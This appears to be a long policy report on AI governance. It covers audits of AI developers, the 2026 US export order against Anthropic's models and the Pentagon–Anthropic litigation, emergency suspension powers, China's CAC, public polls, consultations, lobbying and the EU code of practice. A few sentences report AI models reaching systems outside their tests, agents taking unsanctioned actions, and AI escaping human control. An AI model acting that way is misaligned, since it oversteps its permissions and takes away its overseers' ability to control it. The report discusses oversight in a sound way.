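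The government has to keep enough evaluators to repeat part of each audit and, more importantly, to run some tests the auditor didn't think of. For six companies, a team of perhaps twenty or thirty people could make a useful start, and a body the size of CAISI could staff one if Congress lets it concentrate on the work. The team should occasionally carry out a full evaluation itself, even when a private firm could do it more cheaply, because otherwise its members will lose the skill.

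Someone must also be able to act when an audit finds problems. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory, but the accord's board committees answer only to shareholders. Without a public authority to receive the findings, an audit may help a well-meaning company discover its own mistakes, but it will do little to stop one that knows about the danger and prefers to release the model anyway.

Pledges are worth having while a government builds this capacity, as long as they come with dates and the results are public. They become harmful if officials cite them as a reason not to build it. The accord's first audits should give an early sign of whether the pledges are helping or harming. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that their models had reached systems outside their tests. If every auditor then reports that the controls are working well, Congress should find out who chose the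 tests.

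## Who checks the overseers, especially in an emergency?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, both inside the United States and abroad, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of national security concerns. Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Four days later, a speaker told the House of Lords that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

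The government did not at first publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, as the law journal Just Security pointed out. The journal Lawfare guessed correctly that the department was using export-control law, which lets it impose a licence requirement immediately by writing to a company. The department often sends such letters to chip makers that sell to China, but it had never used one to control who may use an AI model. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the letter to Anthropic cited a rule on military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted all foreign nationals and didn't explain which military uses the models made possible.

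The department lifted the order after 18 days, once Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what the company had changed. Mythos models are unusually good at hacking, so the order may have been justified, but the public had no way to judge whether it was.

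### What each check can correct

Legislators can question officials in public and cut their budgets or attach conditions to them. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House budget hearing that no other agency had reviewed the order to Anthropic and that the law didn't require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). The order had already ended, but Congress could respond by requiring another agency to review future orders. It could also require the federal testing centre to resume publishing its reports as a condition of funding.

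Hearings only work if officials attend. In September the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that it had asked in July for a meeting and got no confirmation for almost two months.

Courts can cancel an order that breaks the law and make officials produce their evidence. But someone has to sue first, and that is usually the regulated company, so courts are better at restraining a regulator that does too much than at forcing action from one that does too little. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court decided that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, so a citizen who thinks a regulator is ignoring a dangerous model will rarely get a court to hear the case.

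Audit offices are better placed to catch neglect because they can read an agency's files and see how many incident reports it received, how many it followed up and how long that took. But their audits can come too late. The audit that exposed the SEC's unfinished inspections of Bear Stearns came out six months after the bank collapsed. A yearly audit of an AI regulator would find such gaps sooner.

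Freedom-of-information laws let anyone ask for an agency's documents. American agencies are supposed to answer within 20 working days but often take much longer, and they can withhold classified material and trade secrets. California exempts incident reports under SB 53 from its public records law. Freedom-of-information laws also cover only existing documents, so they can't make an official explain a decision that nobody wrote down.

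Requiring the agency to publish its reasons and results would make the other checks more useful. A judge could compare the stated reason with the law, and a legislator could ask why the agency rejected a milder measure. Officials will be tempted to publish something vague, so the law should require them to describe the evidence and the alternatives they considered.

### Who sets the technical details

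Legislatures are too slow to write every technical rule. The AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, and in that time ChatGPT appeared and made general-purpose models a central issue. Legislatures therefore leave details to agencies through **delegated rule-making**. Agencies can keep up with the technology, but unelected officials then make choices that determine which companies the law covers.

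The European Commission can change the 10^25 computing threshold through a "delegated act". The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, has three months to object and can extend that by another three. Neither can amend the text. The Parliament needs a majority of all its members (361 of 720) to block the change, so a member's absence has the same effect as a vote for the Commission. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, it could free dozens of models from the duties on systemic risk without any elected body voting in favour.

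Elected members have even less say over the EU's code of practice. Outside experts drafted it, and the Commission and the AI Board judged it adequate. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show they comply with the Act, so the code largely determines what a vague duty such as "mitigate systemic risks" means in practice. The AI Office oversees its revision, and the Parliament has no veto. The Commission can also formally approve the code and give it general validity across the EU, subject to a committee of national officials.

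American agencies have less freedom to interpret their laws than they used to. From 1984, under a doctrine called *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means. They can consider an agency's view but don't have to follow it.

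Suppose Congress required developers to control "deployed" models, and an agency decided that "deployed" included models a developer's own staff use. Before 2024, the agency would have won in court if its reading was reasonable. Now it wins only if the judge thinks its reading is the best one. At the Supreme Court hearing in the case that changed this rule, Justice Elena Kagan used a future AI law as an example and doubted that Congress would want judges to settle such questions. The majority answered that interpreting laws is a judge's job, and that an agency shouldn't be able to expand its own power by finding an ambiguity.

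Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, within limits that courts enforce. *Loper Bright* also leaves judges' deference to agencies mostly intact on factual questions, such as whether a test shows that a model can help make a weapon. A good AI law would therefore state whom it covers, what the agency may never do, and which numbers the agency may change. Legislators could also make major changes lapse after two years unless they vote to keep them. Voting would take them little time and make them publicly responsible for the decision.

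### What an emergency power needs

Even delegated rules take months, but officials might have to stop a model within hours if it is helping attackers shut down hospitals. General emergency laws, which let officials act that quickly, differ in how easily those powers end. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if both Houses of Parliament don't approve them within seven days of receiving them. In the United States, a president can renew a national emergency every year, and Congress can end it only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Presidents have kept the emergency over Iran, which Jimmy Carter declared in 1979, in force for more than four decades.

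An emergency power over AI should expire automatically, and officials should need someone else's consent to extend it. It also needs a trigger narrow enough that a minister can't use it in an ordinary dispute. "National security" is too broad, and a better trigger would be "credible evidence of imminent mass casualties or serious disruption to essential services, which ordinary powers cannot prevent in time".

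One named minister should make the decision, after receiving written advice from the government's testers. If the minister ignores the advice, the later report will show it. The order should cover only the dangerous model or function. It should be able to cover models that a developer uses internally, since the developer's most capable model may not be on sale yet.

| Safeguard | A 14-day emergency order | The June 2026 order to Anthropic |
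|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent grave harm that ordinary powers can't prevent | National security, with little explanation |
| Decision-maker | One minister, with written technical advice | The commerce secretary, with no interagency review |
| Scope | The dangerous function of a named model | All foreign nationals' access, which led to a shutdown for everyone |
| End | Automatic on day 14 | When the department chose, after 18 days |
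| Court review | A hearing within 48 hours | No automatic hearing, and export law excludes most ordinary review |
| Public report | Within 30 days of the end | None required |

### A 14-day suspension, step by step

Suppose two water companies report break-ins overnight. By morning, the government's testers have reproduced the attack with a popular AI model and written to the responsible minister, saying how confident they are. The developer says a fix will take about a week.

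The minister signs an order at noon. It suspends a named model version's ability to operate other computers, but people can still use the model to write letters or answer questions. The order gives the reasons and expires at noon on day 14. Officials send it to the company with the evidence, and to a committee of legislators.

On day 2 a judge hears both sides. The judge decides whether the evidence meets the trigger and whether a narrower order would be enough, not whether the model is safe in general. If some of the evidence is secret, a lawyer with security clearance can challenge it for the company. Suppose the company shows that 40 hospitals rely on the suspended function and that it can monitor them closely. The judge exempts the hospitals and upholds the rest of the order.

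The company delivers its fix on day 7. The testers spend four days trying to get around it, with enough computing power to make many attempts. If they fail, the minister lifts the order on day 11. If they succeed, the minister can ask the legislature to approve another 14 days, but must show the new test results. If the minister does nothing, the order ends on day 14.

Within 30 days of the end of the emergency, the government publishes a report on what it knew, what it ordered and whether the order helped. An audit office checks the report against the files.

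Early court review can limit the cost of a mistaken suspension. If the suspended function earns the company $20 billion a year, a full 14-day suspension costs about $770 million. If the judge finds on day 2 that the testers blamed the wrong model and lifts the order, the loss is about $110 million. Legislators would have to decide whether the state should cover the company's loss. Full compensation might make ministers too cautious, but compensation for orders with no reasonable basis would discourage careless orders.

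A suspension like this would do little about a model whose weights anyone can download. In that case, officials would do better to help the water companies disconnect their control systems.

### What governments prepared in 2026

On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how to respond to AI-agent incidents, which could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The government will also look at how companies could identify and report near misses, and explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI that escapes human control.

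Most of these are plans to draw up further plans. On the same day, the AI minister promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) to "legislate wherever necessary". He recalled that Britain's early laws against child labour in factories achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them, and that in 1833 it appointed inspectors, starting with four for thousands of mills.

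AISI's directors said in their 29 November letter to the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is a reason to prepare for failures as well as try to prevent them. Burnham chose to have the letter published, but a prime minister who found it embarrassing could have tried to keep it private.

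Burnham also told Parliament that whoever attacked the computers of Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before had probably used AI tools. The Prime Minister's Office says the cyber bill will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It also says the Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government has promised only to review whether the new rules should cover its own services, even though the attack was on a ministry. Britain still has no dedicated power to halt a model, so ministers would struggle to issue the 14-day order described above.

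The European Commission can keep a model off the market in an urgent case, but only if the evidence suggests a breach of the AI Act. That power might not help if a model turned out to be dangerous even though its developer had followed every rule. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference, found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment uses public information, so it may miss secret arrangements, but a hospital can't report an incident to a system it doesn't know about.

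### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

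On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. This account comes from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

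The department argued that it couldn't depend on a supplier that might interfere with a military operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote its justification, pointed out that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) adds that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses of its product. The department also has a democratic argument, which is that voters can remove the president who decides how to fight a war but not Anthropic's chief executive.

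Anthropic answered that it had no way to interfere, because the department tests each version of Claude before using it and Anthropic can't change a model or shut it down once it is in the department's systems. It said its restrictions were only contract terms. The company accepted that the government could buy from someone else and offered to help it switch. But it argued that the government had gone much further to punish it for disagreeing in public.

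On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had given it no proper chance to respond first. By then the department no longer defended the claim that Anthropic could access deployed models, and it conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with the company.

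The department had also labelled Anthropic under a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review that label. In April the court refused to suspend it, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority counted Anthropic's shaping of each new version of Claude as "manipulation" that could deny the military a function it wanted, even if the company had good intentions. The majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that any failure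 to notify the company was harmless because it had since been able to respond.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception and did not cover an honest supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that, under the majority's reading, the next supplier would also have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Of the two labels, only the one under the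 2018 law stands for now.

The department had a reasonable case for changing suppliers, and the argument that it misused its power rests on the steps it took beyond that. A ban on all business with military contractors had no basis in law, and it makes little sense to call a company a danger to national security while threatening to declare its product essential. The courts did check the department, but Anthropic could afford years of litigation, whereas a start-up that lost its customers might close before a judge ruled.

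An AI regulator with licensing or emergency powers could punish a company even more severely. A law creating such powers should require evidence of a specific danger and state that public criticism or a refusal to sign a contract doesn't count. Some AI companies may also hesitate to report breaches early, as they are supposed to, because Michael, who wrote the case against one of their competitors, is now building the federal system for those reports.

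### Strong powers and few checks in China

In China, the Cyberspace Administration runs the security assessments and registration required of many AI services before launch. The rules, in force since August 2023, apply to services that could influence public opinion, but not to research or internal use if the company offers nothing to the public.

A 2024 technical standard sets out what the assessment involves and lists 31 kinds of risk. The list begins with content that undermines state power or the socialist system, and also includes discrimination, commercial violations and inaccurate answers. A company must keep at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of a separate set that includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company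 can't pass by making its model avoid politics.

By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had registered 302 generative AI services, and it publishes their names. Officials see each service before the public does and can stop one without waiting for a court. In an emergency, they would probably act faster than any Western government.

The trouble comes when regulators are wrong or have another motive. In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) ordered app stores to remove Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, days after it listed its shares in New York. A year later it fined Didi about $1.2 billion and said it would not publish the violations that concerned national security. Didi accepted the penalty, and its app returned in January 2023, after 18 months. Chinese companies can sue government agencies, but the Communist Party controls the courts,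 and no opposition party can call the CAC's director to a hearing.

The June order to Anthropic also began with a private letter and an unexplained claim about security. But American newspapers reported it within a day, a congressional committee questioned the official responsible, and Anthropic was already suing the government over a different decision. These checks came too late to shorten the shutdown much, if at all, but they made it harder for the government to keep the models offline for 18 months.

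### What should stay secret

Some test results are dangerous to publish. If evaluators find a series of questions that gets a model to explain how to make a virus more contagious, publishing those questions would help the people the test was meant to stop. Publishing a security flaw before it is fixed would likewise help attackers. A result may also reveal what an intelligence agency knows about another country's weapons. Evaluators need to keep some test questions private too, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass.

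None of this justifies hiding that a test took place, whether the model crossed a danger level, what the agency recommended or whether the company complied. When AISI published in July its count of agents' unsanctioned actions, the public learned something important but not how to repeat those actions. Officials also have bad reasons for secrecy, such as avoiding embarrassment or protecting a company they like. In the Anthropic case, the government cited a law that allows it to limit disclosure, but filed its entire record on the court's public docket.

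Delayed release solves part of the problem. Google's security researchers normally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. An AI testing agency could publish its conclusion immediately and its method after the developer has fixed the model. Biological details might have to stay secret for decades. The agency should need approval from an outsider, such as a judge, to withhold anything past the deadline, because its own officials will nearly always see a reason to wait.

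Legislators with security clearance can examine the rest if they have help. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few members of Congress who knew about a secret surveillance programme, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he couldn't evaluate it properly because he wasn't allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer. He could do little more than keep a sealed copy of the letter. A legislator who gets a secret briefing on a model's hacking ability will also be unable to evaluate it properly without a technical adviser who has clearance.

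The legislators also need some control over what they publish. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee sent its report on Russian interference to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, in October 2019. He had to clear it before publication, and it came out nine months later, after a general election. A committee overseeing AI could have the right to publish its main conclusion within 60 days, with the government able to remove specific facts but not the conclusion itself. If the committee thought a removal was unjustified, it could at least say so publicly.

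## Who is heard when AI rules are written?

Legislators, judges and auditors mostly check a regulator after it has acted. Companies and citizens can influence it earlier, while it is still writing the rules. Millions of people have opinions about AI rules, but very few answer formal consultations, and companies have many other ways to reach officials.

### What the public wants

Most Americans think the government is doing too little to regulate AI. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that 76% of 2,980 adults surveyed in October held this view, as did 68% of Republicans and 73% of people who use AI every day. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,320 adults in June and July whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount, 68% chose "too little".

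For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Each person compared pairs of imaginary regulations that put either safety or innovation first, put either governments or companies in charge, and were either national or international. People chose regulations that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference for governments over companies was about a quarter as large, and it came from China, Germany, the UK and the US. Brazilians slightly preferred to let companies regulate themselves.

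Americans want their government to do more about AI, even though most doubt it will do the job well. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Someone can think officials are doing badly and still prefer them to having no regulator. Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in government made no significant difference to whether people supported regulation.

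Confidence also depends on who is in power. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government on AI rose from 54% to 74% between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from Biden to Trump. The share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61% over the same period. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% of 2,140 adults said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well.

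### How the question changes the answer

Small changes in wording can change these numbers a lot. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that in 2025, 47% of Americans had little or no trust in "the U.S." to regulate AI. Pew asked about "the U.S. government" in one survey before that and one after, and got 62% and 67%, so the wording probably explains most of the difference.

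Polls on who should regulate AI seem to contradict one another. Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025) reports that the technology industry was the most popular choice. In *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, respondents preferred independent experts. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) describes strong support for a government agency in a survey for a Harvard research centre. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked voters to choose between government and companies.

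| Poll | Choice offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Balara, 1,001 registered voters, December 2025 | One regulator | Tech industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Up to three trusted regulators | Independent experts 48%, new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21% |
| MediaPost, autumn 2026 | A bipartisan government agency | In favour 74% |
| AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Standards led by government or by companies | Government 62%, companies 24% |

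The industry came first in the Fox News poll only because the poll split government into the states, Congress and the president. Together, those three got 61%, almost the same as the government's share in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

Questions about the states show the same problem. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in early 2026 who should take the lead on regulating AI, 52% said the federal government, 15% said the states and 33% weren't sure. A company lobbying for a single national standard could quote that result, but in the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, 57% opposed Congress using a military spending bill to block state AI rules and 19% supported it. Opposition reached 70% in Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, which asked about a risk to protections for children. When the AI Policy Institute offered a middle option,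 that the states should act until Congress does, half of voters chose it.

Poll results also depend on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one built without AI-specific rules, but only 38% would if the alternative came with safeguards. Campaigners know this and commission polls to pressure politicians. Tech Oversight (2026), which opposes the federal AI bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published polls of likely voters in the two sponsors' districts.

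Across all of these wordings, most Americans want binding rules and few want none. A 66% majority also preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful systems. Polls are much less useful for deciding what an incident report should contain or where to set a computing threshold, because few respondents have thought about these questions. Politicians can also ignore an opinion that doesn't decide many votes. Navigator Research found in October that 21% of Americans put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress, triple the share in December 2025 but far below the 61% who named the cost of living.

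### From notice to reply

Consultations are supposed to supply the detail that polls can't. When an American agency makes a binding rule, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires it to publish the proposal and invite comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. The agency must consider the comments and answer the significant points when it publishes the final rule. If it ignores a serious objection, a court can cancel the rule.

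Suppose an agency proposes that developers report incidents within 72 hours, and a small company shows that it often can't tell a false alarm from a break-in that quickly. The agency can extend the deadline, or keep it and explain that companies may correct their reports later. Even if the company dislikes the answer, it can see the agency's reasoning and challenge it.

Many AI consultations don't involve a binding rule, so officials have no comparable duty to reply. They may be collecting ideas for a strategy or a report. The form of a consultation can also favour some people over others. The European Commission is asking for comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for assessing how certain AI systems affect people's fundamental rights. The people whose rights are at stake can send comments, but organisations that use such systems could also volunteer to test the template, Uuk reports.

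### Three governments ask for comments

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined AI consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia. They sorted the respondents into groups, checked how each government had publicised its consultation, and looked for evidence that the comments had changed anything.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models with downloadable weights | Draft national AI roadmap | Safe and responsible AI |
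| Open for | Five weeks, 2024 | Nine days, 2024 | Two months, 2023 |
| Comments | 326 | 73 | 510, of which 447 public |
| Comments per million people | About 1 | About 1.4 | About 19 |
| Largest groups | Individuals 74%, firms 9% | Academics 58%, private sector 25% | Individuals 36%, firms 24% |
| Reply | A report that didn't show how comments had influenced it | A final roadmap six days after closing | A report linking concerns to planned measures |

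The American agency announced its consultation in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the government's official journal. It asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Colombia's science ministry didn't attach the draft to its call for comments, and one respondent complained of trouble finding it. Australia also held roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants. The official report on Robodebt, a scheme that used automated calculations to demand unlawful repayments from welfare recipients, came out during Australia's consultation and may have made Australians more interested.

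Aaronson and Moreno emphasise that less than 1% of each population took part. A good poll can represent a country by surveying only a thousand people, so the low participation is less of a problem than the fact that respondents chose themselves. Three quarters of the American comments came from individuals, but most of them already had a stake in the dispute over open models, and the anonymous commenters strongly favoured openness.

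The researchers rated none of the three governments "responsive". Colombia's ministry told them that it had included relevant contributions, but the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and didn't mark any changes. Australia's rating seems harsh, because its government explained how comments had led it to set up a temporary expert group. But the researchers wanted evidence that policy had changed, and an advisory group that closed in September 2024 is a modest result.

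These may be some of the better cases, since Aaronson and Moreno chose the countries partly because they published the comments. Some governments don't, so outsiders can't check who responded. *Between Niti and Nyaya* suggests another check, which is to compare the groups a policy document mentions with the people who drafted it or gave evidence. A plan may mention workers and patients often even though none of them helped write it.

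### Lobbying and the 2026 midterms

Companies can lobby governments without waiting for a consultation. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, whereas OpenAI had spent $260,000 in 2023. Meta spent about $26 million, more than twice the yearly budget of CAISI, the federal testing centre, though much of Meta's lobbying concerned other subjects. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in 2025 that the digital industry spent €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels and employed the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists there, compared with the European Parliament's 720 members.

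AI companies and investors also put money into the November 2026 midterm elections. The largest group, Leading the Future, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group wants a single national framework instead of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta set aside about $65 million for its own groups, mainly for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Donors had given or promised these sums by early 2026, and final spending may differ.

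Such groups can influence AI laws without changing anyone's mind about AI. In 2024 Fairshake, a group funded by cryptocurrency companies, spent about $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, mostly on advertisements that didn't mention cryptocurrency. Brown lost, and other politicians could conclude that the industry might spend heavily against them too if they opposed it. An AI group can likewise discourage legislators from sponsoring AI laws by attacking a candidate over taxes or immigration.

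Donors can also offer lawmakers ready-made proposals. After Congress twice failed to block state AI laws, Trump ordered his advisers to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Toscano and Stone (2026) point out in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that Andreessen Horowitz sent Congress its own proposal shortly afterwards.

Money did not decide the midterms, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress. According to voter surveys that Uuk cites, they won partly because of concern about AI and data centres. Two days after the vote, Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The industry now has to influence the content of those standards, which most voters will never read.

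Companies have a right to lobby, and they often have information that legislators need. They also disagree with one another. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 before it passed, while Meta and others were funding campaigns against state regulation. But when AI companies oppose each other, the public is represented only if its interests happen to match one side's.

### How the EU wrote its code of practice

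The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models started far more openly than most AI rules. The AI Office began the drafting in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs ran four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and company governance. They published three drafts for comment and a final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

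The participants weren't equal, however. Article 56 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to invite model providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others may "support the process". The chairs held separate workshops with the providers. In *Coded for privileged access* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that these workshops gave the companies privileged access, while many other participants could do little more than send written comments and vote for questions in an app during large online meetings. They also had only about two weeks to comment on the first draft.

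Critics could point to changes that suited industry. The second draft told companies to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third moved this risk to a list that they could consider. The final code requires them to assess four dangers in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other risks, such as those to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over which ones they include.

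The defence of the workshops is that the chairs had to write instructions for work that only a few companies had done, so they needed to know how long an evaluation takes and which security measures would stop a company's own researchers from working. A voluntary code is also useless if nobody signs it. Access did not let companies control the result. The final code asks for independent external evaluations in many cases, Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

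It's hard to tell how much the workshops mattered, because readers can compare the drafts but can't see who asked for each change or what evidence they gave. Some of the narrowing may have come from experts who wanted the code to focus on catastrophic risks. The AI Office could keep the workshops and publish a summary of each company's requests, with trade secrets removed. It could also hold workshops of the same length for independent evaluators and civil society groups, where they could dispute what the companies had said.

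### Capture without corruption

A regulator can end up serving an industry even if nobody takes a bribe or hopes for a job there. Suppose the AI Office is deciding how many days external evaluators should have with a new model. Only the developers have tested many frontier models, so the office asks them. They all say ten days is enough and send detailed schedules. A consumer group thinks evaluators need forty days but can't prove it, because it has never had access to an unreleased model. A conscientious official will choose a number close to ten, because all the evidence supports it.

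The companies may honestly believe ten days is the right period, because they designed their tests around their own release dates. Next year, the official will judge any new proposal against the ten-day rule. After enough decisions like this, the office's staff may come to see AI much as the companies do. Hiring from the companies can strengthen this effect.

There is good evidence from environmental regulation that this influence starts early. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 American rules on toxic air pollution. Before proposing these rules, the Environmental Protection Agency had well over a hundred times as many informal contacts with industry as with public interest groups. By the time the public could comment, officials had chosen the basic approach. Some of the contact with industry was unavoidable because the factories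 had the emissions data.

AI regulators depend on industry for information even more than pollution regulators do, because outsiders can measure the smoke from a chimney but not what happens inside a developer's offices. The most useful protection against this dependence is a second source of information. An office with its own evaluators could test a few models for forty days and see what the evaluators find after day ten. It could also pay a university to do this, or ask Britain's AISI about its experience. Excluding the companies would be worse, because the office would then write rules without knowing how developers work.

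### The EU's Advisory Forum

The AI Act sets up an Advisory Forum to advise the Commission and the AI Board. Its members come from industry, start-ups, small businesses, civil society and academia. The Commission appoints most of them and must balance commercial with non-commercial interests, and small companies with larger ones. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do the European standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Company employees do much of the work in the standards organisations, so those three seats may tilt the forum somewhat towards industry.

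On 16 November 2026, at its second meeting, the forum elected two co-chairs for the next two years. Uuk reports that Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese AI analytics company Starkdata represents commercial ones. Neither works for a frontier developer. The members also adopted rules of procedure, heard about the AI Office's enforcement work, and discussed whether to advise on AI companions or AI agents.

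The forum is better balanced than the code's workshops were, but it has little power. It gives opinions when the Commission or the Board asks for them, and neither has to follow them. It also started too late to influence the code of practice, which the experts had finished more than a year earlier. Members with equal seats still have unequal resources. A large company can assign several employees to prepare for a meeting, while a small charity may send someone who also covers five other laws.

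The forum must publish a yearly report on its activities. The Commission could make the forum's advice harder to ignore by asking for an opinion before each major guideline or revision of the code, publishing that opinion, and explaining in writing which parts it rejected. Both co-chairs should also be able to put a subject on the agenda, so that the Commission can't avoid awkward advice by not asking for it.

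### What would make the process fairer

A lobbying register shows who is trying to influence officials and how much they spend. American lobbyists file reports every quarter, but they don't have to name each official they met or say what they asked for. Britain's statutory register covers only lobbyists who work for outside clients, so a company's own employees don't appear in it. Since 2025, the European Commission has required its managers, as well as its commissioners, to publish their meetings with lobbyists. An AI regulator could require the same of all staff who draft rules, and have them publish any text a company supplied. Journalists could then compare that text with the final rule, though a register doesn't reduce a company's influence.

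Civil society groups also need money to do technical work. AI regulators could copy a system used by the California Public Utilities Commission. Utilities reimburse consumer groups for the costs of taking part in the commission's cases if it decides that the groups made a "substantial contribution" to the outcome. For AI, the money could come from the fees that fund the regulator. Small groups would need some of it in advance, because they can't afford to work for a year and hope for repayment. Someone other than the regulator should award the money, or groups may hesitate to criticise the office that pays them. Groups should also disclose their other donors, since some campaigners on both sides of the AI debate depend on a few rich people or companies.

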